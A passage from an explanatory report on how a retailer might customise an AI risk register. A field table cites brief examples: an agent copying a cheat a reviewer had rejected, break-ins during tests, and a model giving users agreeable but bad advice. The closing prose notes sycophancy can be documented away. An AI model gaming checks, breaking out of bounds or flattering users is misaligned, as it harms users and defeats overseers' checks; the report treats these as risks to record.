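| Confidence in the cause, and a date to look again | Anthropic's first explanation of the break-ins was provisional |
| Other companies that could have prevented the failure | Railway could have delayed the deletion |
| Evidence of harm other than complaints and ratings | Users liked a model that gave them bad advice |
| Stage: test, trial or live service | The break-ins happened during tests |
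| Other agents involved, and who governs them | An agent copied a cheat that a reviewer had rejected |

Customisation can therefore separate causes that share a label and add tests to the register. It can make one person accountable for the whole result of a team of the retailer's own agents. It can also define a deployer's intended use, though not a developer's. When a failure involves several companies, customisation works only to the extent that the retailer's contracts cover them.

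The mapping cannot answer the scientific questions that Ziosi and colleagues identify. A field for "effectiveness of control" is easy to add, but staff will fill it with a guess if nobody has good evidence of how well the control works. The mapping also cannot make another company's agent follow the retailer's rules.

Customisation can even make matters worse when failures coincide across shops. If every shop defines a wrong refund statement in its own way, neither the supplier nor a regulator can add up the reports. A few common fields, such as the model version, the date and the failure mode, would solve much of this, but the shops would have to agree on them or somebody would have to require them.

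The freedom to customise also allows risks to be left out. A company that profits from an agreeable assistant can decide that sycophancy is not a significant risk, document the decision and still have a properly maintained risk register.
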